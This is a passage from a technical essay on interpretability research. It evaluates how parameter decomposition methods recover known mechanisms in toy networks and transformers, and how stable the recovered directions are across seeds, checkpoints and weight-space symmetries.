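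The variant in the last row has a two-by-two identity matrix in the middle, which passes the two numbers on unchanged. That matrix performs the same operation on every input, so the correct decomposition treats it as one rank-two mechanism that is always in use. A method that rewards narrow components might wrongly split it into five, one for each feature. The stochastic method instead returned five subcomponents for W and two for the identity matrix. Those two have no individual meaning, because many other pairs of rank-one matrices also sum to the identity.

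Vigouroux and Sharkey ran their targeted method on the same network. The method returned the whole identity matrix when they targeted three features, but only the part that a single feature uses when they targeted that feature alone. A component found with a narrow target can therefore be part of a broader mechanism, even when the method works as intended.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

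Braun and colleagues' next network is trained to turn each of 100 inputs xᵢ, which lie between −1 and 1 and are mostly zero, into xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix maps the inputs into a residual stream with 1,000 entries, and a single MLP layer with only 50 neurons computes the functions. Training finds a solution with a lower loss than assigning one neuron to each of 50 inputs and none to the rest. This solution spreads each function over several neurons and uses each neuron for several functions, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation.

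A neuron's contribution to a function is measured by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads the input by how strongly it writes to the matching output. A correct component should have the same pattern of contributions as the full network has for one input.

They gave their method 130 components, because some usually stop being used during training, and it learned one for each of the 100 functions. They then turned on only input 42 and ablated a random half of the components. The output changed a great deal when component 42 was among those ablated, and barely changed otherwise. The separation was less clean on ordinary inputs. Some components also carried part of a second function, so ablating apparently unrelated components sometimes caused a large error.

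The stochastic method found 100 subcomponents in the matrix that feeds the neurons, and their contributions closely matched the network's. Braun and colleagues' earlier method had split the matrix that carries the neurons' results back to the residual stream into about 100 components, one for each input. The stochastic method instead found 50 subcomponents in that matrix that tended to be active together whatever the input, which suggests a single mechanism of rank 50.

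*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges that its authors had not known which answer to expect, and concludes that the earlier answer came from a poor choice of k, the number of components allowed to be active. They used the newer method's output to help decide the answer for this matrix, so the experiment did not compare the method with a known answer.

Linear algebra also gives a reason to favour the single mechanism. A component that served only input 7 would need a reading vector orthogonal to the neuron activations that the other 99 inputs produce. Those activations will generally span all 50 dimensions, so no such vector exists. The matrix that feeds the neurons doesn't have this limit, because it reads from a stream with 1,000 dimensions, which easily has room for 100 separate reading vectors.

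The subcomponents that the stochastic method finds depend on how heavily training penalises causal importance. If the penalty is too small, one input activates many subcomponents of the first matrix. If it is too large, the second matrix splits into roughly one piece for each input, and the importance values fall well below 1. Reconstruction error also rises when the penalty is too large, so a researcher who didn't know the correct decomposition could still notice the problem. Too small a penalty is harder to detect in a language model, because the only sign is more active subcomponents and nobody knows how many there should be.

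Vigouroux and Sharkey used this network to test whether their method could find a few mechanisms without decomposing the whole network. They chose three of the 100 inputs as targets and recovered exactly three mechanisms in the first matrix. Five available subcomponents were enough, and training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

### When the known answer is in doubt

The network may not be computing 100 functions. The random vectors that represent its inputs are not exactly at right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.03, so each output picks up a little of the other inputs through the residual stream. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leakage is equivalent to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training labels. The network's advantage over the 50-function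 solution grows with the amount of mixing and vanishes without it.

The 100 subcomponents can still accurately describe how the weights treat each input. But "computes the ReLU of input 7" may be the wrong description of what one of them does, even though the whole experiment was based on that description.

The network in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) may be a replacement. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim train a version of the original network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalizes large errors much more and makes ignoring half the functions a poor strategy. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the trained network's solution as a code in which each input uses its own small set of neurons. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim substituted codes they had designed by hand, the loss was only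 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained network. The fact that a hand-built copy works almost as well is much better evidence of the mechanism than an argument about what the task requires.

### One function spread across several layers

To test whether the method could find mechanisms that span layers, Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two MLP layers. They allowed 200 components and expected about 100 to go unused. The method again found components for individual functions, with neurons in both layers, but more components combined two functions than in the one-layer network.

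The stochastic method found one component for each of the 100 inputs, and one for each of the 102 inputs in a network with 51 neurons in three layers. The earlier method had not worked well on networks with more than two layers. In the two-layer network, though, the subcomponents' contributions were systematically a little too large, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* does not explain why. Results on both networks also varied with the random seed.

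Each of the stochastic method's subcomponents belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that spans two layers is split into at least two subcomponents. The researchers grouped these themselves, using what they already knew about the networks' mechanisms. These experiments therefore show that the method finds the right subcomponents, but they don't test whether anyone could group them correctly in an unfamiliar network. Bushnaq and colleagues later introduced an explicit method for grouping subcomponents, but seldom used it in their analysis of a language model.

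### Four tests of L3D

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four networks of increasing difficulty. The method searches for directions that can rebuild the gradients of individual samples. On the five-feature network, it learned five directions almost exactly parallel to the true ones. It left 19% of the gradients unexplained, which the researchers attribute to interference between features. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for the matching feature, and a large enough move switched that feature off.

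In the most informative test, Chrisman and colleagues filled a ten-by-ten matrix A with random values between 0 and 3 and trained a small network to turn x into Ax. Each input should then have one mechanism, which adds that input's share to all ten outputs. The mechanisms have to share weights, so their directions are not at right angles. L3D found ten directions, each strongly tied to one input, with an error of 6.4%. Multiplying the weights along each direction gave estimates of the entries of A, up to a scale factor, and these estimates explained 92% of the variation in the true entries.

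The next network had 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in each group were always active together. Each mechanism should therefore serve one group and have rank five. Chrisman and colleagues allowed L3D eight directions of rank three. Six of them matched the groups and two went unused. But rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones, so L3D identified the groups but not the rank of the mechanisms.

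The last network squares each of five inputs, using four hidden layers. Five directions matched the five inputs, but with an error of 32%. Much of this error probably arose because L3D could use only a tenth of the coefficients, which with five directions is an average of half a direction per sample. With three directions, it found three of the five functions. With ten or fifteen, it still learned directions tied to single inputs and reduced the error, while only a few more directions went unused. Several directions probably shared one function, so a researcher could not have inferred from the number of directions in use that the network computes five functions.

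In most of these experiments, Chrisman and colleagues also gave L3D exactly as many directions as there were mechanisms. A correct count is therefore weaker evidence for L3D than for the stochastic method, which had 20 subcomponents available and used five.

### A two-step circuit in a small transformer

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the stochastic method to a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLP layers. Its input is a sequence of 64 tokens in which a special token S appears at a random position and again at the end. The network has to predict the token that followed the first S. For example, if the sequence contains "S 12", the answer is 12.

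Two attention layers can solve this in two steps. In the first layer, the position holding 12 attends to the S before it and records that it follows an S. In the second layer, the final S attends to the position with that record and copies its token. Researchers call the head that does the second step an induction head.

Each layer has a query matrix and a key matrix, which together determine where a position attends, and a value matrix, which determines what it copies. Christensen and Smith allowed 100 subcomponents in each of these six matrices. In five of them, the method used only one subcomponent, which was active at the positions where the two-step account requires it. The first layer's key subcomponent was also active at about 18% of randomly chosen positions, which the account doesn't predict.

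Christensen and Smith tested what that subcomponent does by removing the positional information from the query for the token after the first S. The attention from that token to the S fell from 1.0 to 0.09. They conclude that the subcomponent lets each token attend to the one before it based on position.

The second layer's value matrix used 11 subcomponents, about five of them at a time. Christensen and Smith explain that one direction is not enough to distinguish 128 possible tokens. That is reasonable, but the two-step account doesn't specify the number of subcomponents, so it can't be used to check whether 11 is correct.

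The decomposed network also differed internally from the original, even though their predictions were almost identical. Their attention was almost identical in the second layer, with a KL divergence of 0.002, but the divergence in the first layer was 0.385. Perhaps most of this comes from positions that have no effect on the answer, since training used only the final prediction, but a researcher trying to explain the first layer would still need to know about the difference.

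Christensen and Smith also compared their result with an SVD, from which they removed singular components until the output changed too much. The stochastic method needed fewer components. However, the SVD procedure could remove only the smallest remaining component of each matrix, so a better choice of singular components might have reduced the difference.

### GPT-2 small without an answer key

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP layer were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Removing these directions from the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport.

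With so little text, the method can invent a mechanism and write it into components that the two sentences don't otherwise use. For example, it can make a few components in the last layer promote "golf" and "basketball". Other components can cancel the addition, so the total still equals the original weights. Christensen and Smith often saw the method concentrate computation in the last layer in this way. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at each training step, so that an invented mechanism could not rely on all of its parts being present.

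There is no list of GPT-2's true mechanisms to check the decomposition against. The best available check is to edit the original model instead of the decomposed one, as they did, because editing a mechanism that the decomposition invented would probably have little effect on the original. They report that the effects were largely confined to the intended sentence, and they also checked the edits on 100 other factual sentences. But factual sentences are a narrow sample of text, and Vigouroux and Sharkey found heavy side effects on general text when they decomposed another model using only two prompts.

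Christensen and Smith also tested where the model stores the basketball fact. They zeroed the whole MLP layer in which an edit would most easily change the fact, and the model still gave the right answer. They say this shows conclusively that the fact is not stored there, but a second copy elsewhere could have preserved the answer. The evidence better supports their more cautious statement that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers.

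### What toy networks leave out

The methods look for parts of a network, only a few of which matter on any one input, and the toy tasks have that structure. Their inputs are mostly zero, their functions are separate, and a few low-rank parts are usually enough for any one input. Success on these networks shows that a method can find such parts when they exist, but it is weak evidence that a language model has them. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and they note that calling components a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that non-toy networks have true mechanisms.

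More toy networks with no separate parts to find would help. The identity matrix is a small example, and the earlier method failed on it. Networks with duplicate mechanisms would also be useful, like the copying network where Vigouroux and Sharkey's method showed gaps.

Planting a known mechanism in a larger trained network would test a method under more realistic conditions, because the method would have to find it among thousands of learned mechanisms. For example, a researcher could add a rank-one matrix to a language model so that a rare phrase produces a chosen word, then give the model to someone else to decompose. If no component matched the planted matrix, the method would have missed a real mechanism. The test could not count the components that match no real mechanism, because the model's other mechanisms would be unknown. A planted matrix might also be easier to find than a learned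 one if it overlapped less with other mechanisms.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers a natural-language model as a testbed with a "known reference basis" of sparse neurons. In its example, a circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of the model's probability for the word "eat" when the other neurons are set to zero. Removing the 11 leaves 20% of the original probability, so something outside the circuit also contributes. The basis is known, but the mechanisms are less certain, because the 11 neurons were chosen by ablation and the choice could reflect that method's errors.

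Models that researchers have already edited could provide a more direct test with little extra work. For example, Vigouroux and Sharkey exchanged the "np" and "pd" completions in a model, and a new decomposition of the edited model should return the swapped writing vectors. The test would be fairer with a method unrelated to the one used to make the edit, because parameter decomposition has already found those pieces.

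## Whether the direction recurs across seeds, checkpoints and equivalent parameter settings

Researchers have no known ground truth for a language model to check a direction against, so they often check whether the direction recurs when they repeat the work. They can repeat four things, and recurrence means something different for each.

| What the researcher repeats | What changes | What recurrence supports |
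|---|---|---|
| The method, on the same network | The method's random choices | The search is reliable |
| The method, on new text | The sample behind the calculation | The direction is not an accident of one sample |
| The method, at another checkpoint | The weights, after more or less training | The direction lasts through training |
| The training too, from a new seed | Every weight | Networks trained this way tend to learn the direction |

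A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and a seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. Singular components depend only on the weights, Hessian eigenvectors depend on the weights and the text, and learned subcomponents depend on the weights, the text and the seed.

The usual measure is the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors, ignoring the sign where it is arbitrary. A low similarity doesn't always mean something in the network has changed, because some calculations leave a vector almost undetermined.

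### The eigengap

Take the symmetric matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so its eigengap is 1, and its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding a disturbance ε to both off-diagonal entries turns the eigenvectors by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2ε / gap.

With ε = 0.01, the eigenvectors turn by about 0.6°. If the rows are (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the gap between the eigenvalues is 0.01 and the same disturbance turns the eigenvectors by about 32°. If the eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular vectors are eigenvectors before the disturbance, and even a tiny disturbance of this form leaves only the pair at 45°.

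The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this to matrices of any size. If E is the disturbance and ‖E‖ is its largest singular value, then

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ,

where δ is the distance from the original eigenvalue to the nearest of the other eigenvalues after the disturbance. For the two matrices above, this allows turns of 0.6° and 38°, close to the real ones. *DiSC* (2022) gives the version for the whole space spanned by the leading eigenvectors, in which δ separates the leading eigenvalues from the rest. As *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) explains, the bound grows in proportion to the disturbance and shrinks in proportion to the gap.

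*Matrix Perturbation* (2023) presents the theorem for singular vectors and notes that random noise in a low-rank matrix can change them less than the bound allows. In the random-matrix example given earlier, 1,024 singular values lie between 0.64 and 1.92, so neighbours are about 0.00125 apart on average. A disturbance of size 0.01 is eight times that gap and can mix neighbouring singular vectors thoroughly. But a component with a singular value of 3 lies 1.08 above the largest of these, and the same disturbance can turn its vectors by only about half a degree.

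This is the basis of the objection about close singular values that Millidge and Black rejected in 2022. A commenter on their post raised it after noticing that nearly all the values plotted for one attention head looked like either 10 or 0. Millidge and Black replied that the plot was misleading because the head's matrix has an effective rank of 64, and the sudden drop after the 64th value dominated the logarithmic scale. When they replotted only the first 64 values, the decay was roughly exponential, down to about 0.6.

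That reply answers only part of the objection, because singular values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale get closer together as they shrink. If they fell exponentially from 10 to 0.6, each would be about 4% below the one before, so the gap would be about 0.44 at the top and 0.03 at the bottom. A disturbance of size 0.05 could turn the first singular vectors by at most about 7°, but it could mix the last ones with each other to any degree.

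In such cases, comparing subspaces makes more sense. Suppose the eigenvalues are 5.01, 5.00 and 1.00 and the disturbance has size 0.05. The first two eigenvectors can turn by any angle within the plane they span, but the plane tilts by less than 1°. More generally, it is better to compare subspaces when the values within a group differ by less than the size of the disturbance and a much wider gap separates the group from the rest.

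The standard measure for two k-dimensional subspaces is

overlap = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖P vᵢ‖²,

where P projects onto the old subspace and v₁, …, vₖ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the new one. It is the average share of each new vector's squared length that lies in the old subspace. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1, and random ones in n dimensions average k/n. A high overlap supports a claim about the subspace, but not a label for one vector inside it.

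### Rerunning a decomposition on the same network

Learned subcomponents have no eigenvalues, and each run lists them in a different order. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the mean max cosine similarity. For each object a in decomposition A, they find the most similar object in decomposition B, and then average:

MMCS(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σₐ max_b cos(a, b).

For example, if A contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) while B contains (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the best matches score 1 and 0.8, and the average is 0.9.

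They ran their method on the same 67-million-parameter model with different seeds, and did the same for transcoders.

| Objects compared across seeds | Mean max cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Subcomponents: writing vectors u | 0.48 |
| Subcomponents: reading vectors v | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents: whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| Subcomponents merged into larger components | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output, one layer each | 0.44 |
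| Transcoders trained on the final output, several layers | 0.35 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's activations, one layer each | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's activations, several layers | 0.61 |
| Subcomponents before training: u, v | 0.13, 0.13 |
| Subcomponents before training: rank-one matrices | 0.01 |

The rank-one figure looks much worse than the figures for u and v, but this is mostly arithmetic. To find the cosine of two matrices, one multiplies matching entries, adds the products and divides by the lengths. For u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ, the entry in row i and column j contributes u₁ᵢv₁ⱼu₂ᵢv₂ⱼ, and the sum factors into (u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂). Therefore

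cos(u₁v₁ᵀ, u₂v₂ᵀ) = cos(u₁, u₂) × cos(v₁, v₂).

Two subcomponents whose vectors both match at 0.7 have a matrix similarity of only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The single-vector figures, about 0.5, are therefore a fairer comparison with the transcoders' 0.81. The matrix figure is far above its starting value of 0.01 and slightly above the product of the single-vector figures, 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.25. This suggests that a subcomponent with a good match for u tends to have a good match for v, provided that the single-vector comparison ignored signs.

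The average doesn't show how many subcomponents recur. The average for u would be 0.48 if 43% of the subcomponents had a match at 0.95 and the rest matched no better than before training. A researcher could then keep the subcomponents that recur and distrust the others. But the average would also be 0.48 if every subcomponent had a mediocre match, and then none of them would be reliable as individual vectors.

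Plain cosines can also make two runs look more different than they are. Suppose one run finds the reading vector (1, 0) and the other finds (0.5, 0.87), which gives a cosine of 0.5. If the second coordinate of real activations is almost always zero, both vectors detect only the first coordinate, and doubling the length of the second run's writing vector makes the two subcomponents equivalent. Weighting each dimension by how much the activations vary along it would fix this. Bushnaq and colleagues do this when they compare attention heads, and the same could be done across seeds.

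### Whether many decompositions are equally good

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They argue that neural networks learn easily partly because many settings of the weights work well. There may likewise be many optimal decompositions, all faithful to the network, instead of one true set of mechanisms. On this view, agreement between seeds is desirable but less important than faithfulness.

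The two-by-two identity matrix shows when this can happen. One can split it into one piece per coordinate or into pieces along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the two numbers it receives vary independently on every input, both splits need both pieces almost all the time, and training favours neither. But if half the inputs have the form (x, 0) and the other half (0, x), the first split needs one piece per input while the second needs two, so the penalty on causal importance favours the first.

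So equally good alternatives should arise mainly among subcomponents that the network uses together. If that explained most of the disagreement between two runs, their individual subcomponents would differ but the larger components formed by merging them would agree. Merging raises the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32, which counts somewhat against the explanation, though the merging procedure may have grouped the wrong subcomponents.

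The runs may also have stopped at different imperfect solutions. The published decomposition breaks down under a long adversarial search, so it isn't optimal. Running the same search on decompositions from several seeds would help to test this explanation. If the most robust decompositions also resemble each other most, better training might converge on a single answer. The case for many equally good answers would be much stronger if robust decompositions differ from each other as much as fragile ones do.

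The transcoder figures show that repeatability across seeds depends at least as much on the training objective as on the kind of object. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output, as they did the subcomponents, the transcoders matched across seeds no better than the subcomponents. Locally trained transcoders have less freedom to vary because they must reproduce every activation in a layer, but some of those activations have no effect on the output, and Bushnaq and colleagues regard reproducing them as fitting noise. These transcoders were the most repeatable objects in the table, but they preserved the model's output less well than the subcomponents for the same number of active pieces.

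### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

Researchers have studied the effect of seeds much more thoroughly for sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations rather than parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that often fewer than half of the features recur across seeds. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary. The survey recommends publishing a measure of stability alongside the reconstruction error.

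Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured recurrence for each feature instead of reporting a single average. They trained 96 autoencoders on the activations of one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order, so only the random starting values differed. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

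The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their automatic labels more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable features also worsened the predictions less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for the difference in frequency.

As a group, though, the unstable features pointed into much the same part of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using synthetic 32-dimensional data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly from every seed, but the directions they found in the plane had a recurrence of about 25%. As with equal eigenvalues, the data determined the plane much better than the vectors inside it.

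In GPT-2 the shared subspace is large. The stable features had an effective rank of about 80% of the activation space's dimensions, and the unstable ones about 60%. Two random subspaces of the latter size would overlap by about 0.6, so agreement between seeds is less surprising than it would be for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their experiments don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

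The problem would be worse if this analysis were repeated on weights. The subcomponents of a matrix sum to that matrix whatever the seed, so together they must span every direction it reads from or writes to. Comparing the full spans from two runs would therefore show a large overlap even if the runs had no subcomponent in common. The comparison is informative only for small groups of subcomponents, such as those active on one kind of text.

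Stability also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Allowing 80 active features instead of 32 raised the share of unstable features from 5% to 12%. An older design, which penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active features, left less than 1% of features unstable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. A stability figure therefore means little without the reconstruction accuracy, because a researcher can gain stability by accepting a worse reconstruction.

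### New text and later checkpoints

For directions computed from text, the disturbance E is partly sampling error. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) concerns this situation, in which a researcher has eigenvectors from a sample and wants to know how close they are to those of the whole population. The original theorem requires eigenvalues from both matrices. The variant requires only the population's gap, at the cost of a factor of two for a single eigenvector:

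sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap.

Suppose a Hessian estimated from 1,000 texts has a sampling error of 0.5, and the relevant eigenvalue gap is also 0.5. The bound on the sine of the eigenvector's rotation is then 2, which rules out nothing because no sine exceeds 1. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 100,000 texts would reduce it to about 0.05 and limit the rotation to about 12°. In practice, a researcher can split the texts in half, compute the eigenvectors on each half, and discard those that don't match.

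More text of the same kind reduces sampling error but doesn't remove real differences between kinds of text. If an eigenvector computed on novels still differs from one computed on code when both samples are large, the direction depends on the kind of text, and the label should specify which kind was used.

Checkpoints from one training run are easier to compare than separately trained networks because each coordinate refers to the same weight throughout. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer tracked the leading Hessian eigenvectors of three ten-class image classifiers during training. The space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors at about step 100 overlapped substantially with the corresponding space much later in training, while the space spanned by the next ten changed quickly.

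The smallest of these networks has about 90,000 weights, so two random ten-dimensional subspaces would overlap by only about 0.0001. When Gur-Ari and colleagues varied the number of eigenvectors, the overlap stayed fairly constant up to nine and then fell steadily, which links the dimension of the persistent space to the number of classes, or one fewer. The individual eigenvectors in that space were less stable, sometimes rotating quickly and sometimes seeming almost fixed.

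They explain this with a simplified model that has two classes, each concentrated at a single point, and a classifier with no hidden layer. The Hessian has only two positive eigenvalues, and the plane spanned by their eigenvectors depends only on the two points, so it stays fixed during training. The two eigenvalues are equal, so the individual eigenvectors within the plane are not determined. The persistent structure here comes from the classes in the data. These findings give little support for naming individual eigenvectors, especially in a language model, which has tens of thousands of possible next tokens instead of ten classes.

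A direction can also persist because training hardly changed the weights. If a layer is frozen at its random starting values, its singular vectors stay the same at every checkpoint although the layer has learned nothing. It therefore helps to report how far the weight matrix moved between the two checkpoints. A singular vector that barely turns while the matrix changes a great deal is better evidence than one from a matrix that hardly moved.

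### Permuted and rescaled networks

Comparing the weights of two networks trained from different seeds requires aligning their hidden units first. In a layer with two hidden units whose outgoing weights are 2 and 3, swapping the units along with all their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. But the direction that increases the weight of 2 now has its single non-zero entry in a different position, so its cosine similarity with the original direction is zero, even though it has the same effect on the output. The units in a layer of 100 can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways without changing the function.

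The usual remedy is to pair up units that respond similarly to the same inputs, then reorder one network to match the other. Separately trained networks are rarely exact reorderings of each other, so the pairing may be poor and hide a shared direction. The pairing can also create similarity, because it is chosen as the best match from a huge number of possible pairings. Aligning two untrained networks the same way would show how much similarity the search alone produces.

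No nonlinear function acts separately on each coordinate of a transformer's residual stream, so one can rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and obtain almost exactly the same function. Reordering alone therefore can't align the residual streams of two networks. Vectors that write to the stream can still be compared by projecting each one into tokens with its own network's unembedding matrix, since tokens mean the same thing in both networks.

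Networks with ReLU units have another symmetry. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes how multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z).

This rescaling can change the direction of a Hessian eigenvector. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses a network with only two weights, u and v, that computes f(x) = uvx. The loss ½(uv − 1)² is zero whenever uv = 1. At any such point, the Hessian has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²), and its leading eigenvector points along (v, u) with eigenvalue u² + v².

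| Weights (u, v) | Function | Leading eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | f(x) = x | (0.71, 0.71) | 2 |
| (2, 0.5) | f(x) = x | (0.24, 0.97) | 4.25 |
| (10, 0.1) | f(x) = x | (0.01, 1.00) | 100.01 |

The eigenvector turns by 31° between the first and second rows, and the eigenvalue more than doubles, although the network computes the same function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) shows that changing the parameters without changing the function can make any minimum look arbitrarily sharp or flat, as measured by the non-zero eigenvalues.

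In larger networks, rescaling can move the leading directions from one layer to another. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) considers two ReLU layers, with the first layer's weights multiplied by λ and the second's divided by λ. The curvature within the first layer falls by a factor of λ², the curvature within the second rises by the same factor, and the cross-terms between them stay the same. Haink found that the leading eigenvectors of a small classifier lie in the later layers much more than expected from the layers' sizes. This holds for the trained weights, but rescaling them could give an equivalent network whose leading eigenvectors lie mainly in the first layer.

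Rescaling can also change the SVD of a single matrix without changing the network's output. If a ReLU layer's weight matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), its leading reading vector lies at 27° to the horizontal axis. Multiplying the second row by 10 and dividing that unit's outgoing weights by 10 moves the vector to 53°. GPT-2's MLP layers lack this exact symmetry because they use a smoother function than the ReLU. Its attention heads have a similar symmetry, but Millidge and Black avoided the problem by decomposing each head's OV matrix, a product in which the rescaling cancels.

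A direction can have the same effect after rescaling even when its entries change. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) rescaled a two-layer ReLU classifier without changing its predictions. This changed the Hessian's eigenvalues, but not the connection between its leading eigenvectors and the decision boundary, where the predicted class switches. The paper doesn't explain why. The two-weight network offers a possible explanation, because its leading eigenvector is always the direction that changes the product uv fastest.

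To compare directions in two networks by their effects on the output, a researcher can move each network a small distance along its own direction, record how the predictions change on a fixed set of texts, and compute the cosine between the two lists of changes. Permuting or rescaling the units doesn't change the predictions, so the cosine would be 1 for matching directions in two equivalent networks. However, different mechanisms can have the same effect on the chosen texts.

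### Bilinear layers trained from different seeds

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a case in which separately trained networks need no alignment. A bilinear layer computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them unit by unit, with no other nonlinearity. Its output along any chosen direction is therefore xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights. Writing Q in terms of its eigenvectors gives

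xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + ….

Each eigenvector contributes separately, and its sign doesn't matter because the overlap is squared. The order of the hidden units doesn't affect Q, because Q is a sum over them. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by some number and dividing its outgoing weights to compensate also leaves Q unchanged.

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers on handwritten digits and computed a separate Q for each digit. They could compare eigenvectors across networks by projecting them back through the embedding into pixels, which are the same for every network. Across five runs, the leading eigenvectors for a given digit had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, and larger networks tended to agree more closely. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit barely reduced accuracy, so the patterns that recurred also accounted for most of the classifiers' accuracy.

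This is the best evidence here that individual directions can recur across separately trained networks, but the task makes recurrence more likely. All the networks were given the same centred images, and the leading eigenvectors often resemble a typical digit or one of its strokes. Any classifier that learned a template for 5 would probably have a similar eigenvector. Comparing the eigenvectors for 5 in one network with those for other digits in another would show how much of the similarity is specific to 5.

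In another experiment, Pearce and colleagues used a task with a known rule. The network had to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the required similarity. They could check this direction against the rule, which gives stronger evidence than repeating the training.

A component's label can be correct even if the component doesn't recur, because two networks can solve the same problem in different ways. The component may do exactly what its label describes in one network and be absent from the other. Failure to recur refutes only the broader claim that networks of this kind tend to learn the component.

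### Artefacts that recur

A direction can recur for reasons unrelated to its label. *Dissecting Hessian* (Wu, Wu et al., 2020) compared networks trained from different random starts. The leading eigenvectors of each layer's Hessian spanned very similar subspaces in different networks, even though the networks' weights were nearly orthogonal. The overlap peaked when the number of eigenvectors equalled the layer's number of outputs, such as 120 in one layer of a small image classifier.

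Wu and colleagues attribute this recurrence to the average input rather than to a shared mechanism. They approximate the layer's curvature along uvᵀ as a product of two parts, one for u and one for v, as K-FAC does. Most layers receive their input from a ReLU, so no entry is negative and the average input is large. One reading direction v₁, close to that average, therefore dominates the curvature. In a layer with m outputs, the top m eigenvectors all read along v₁, and their writing directions together span the output space.

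The writing directions then have no effect on the comparison, because both networks' subspaces include all of them. For the same reason, the networks' output units don't need to be aligned. The overlap reduces to the squared cosine between the two average inputs. If the entries of the average input are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each of two unrelated networks, this cosine is typically about 0.75, which gives an overlap of about 0.56. With 400 inputs to the layer, random subspaces of the same size would overlap by only 0.0025.

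Such a direction could also pass several other tests. Moving the weights along it raises the loss much more than a random move does, and the effect repeats on new text. A specificity test is the most likely to expose it, because nearly every input overlaps with the average input and would therefore be affected. Another check is to change the suspected cause. Batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's inputs, prevents any single reading direction from dominating to the same degree, and Wu and colleagues often found that the structure weakened or disappeared in networks trained with it.

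Some regularities exist before training. Haink found that, at random initialisation, the Hessian of one layer already had a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, and attributed this to the data and the structure of the network. Comparing two untrained networks with different seeds on the same data would show how much recurrence comes from these sources. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control for sparse autoencoders and found that the share of stable features fell sharply on a randomly initialised GPT-2, even though automatic labels could still score well.
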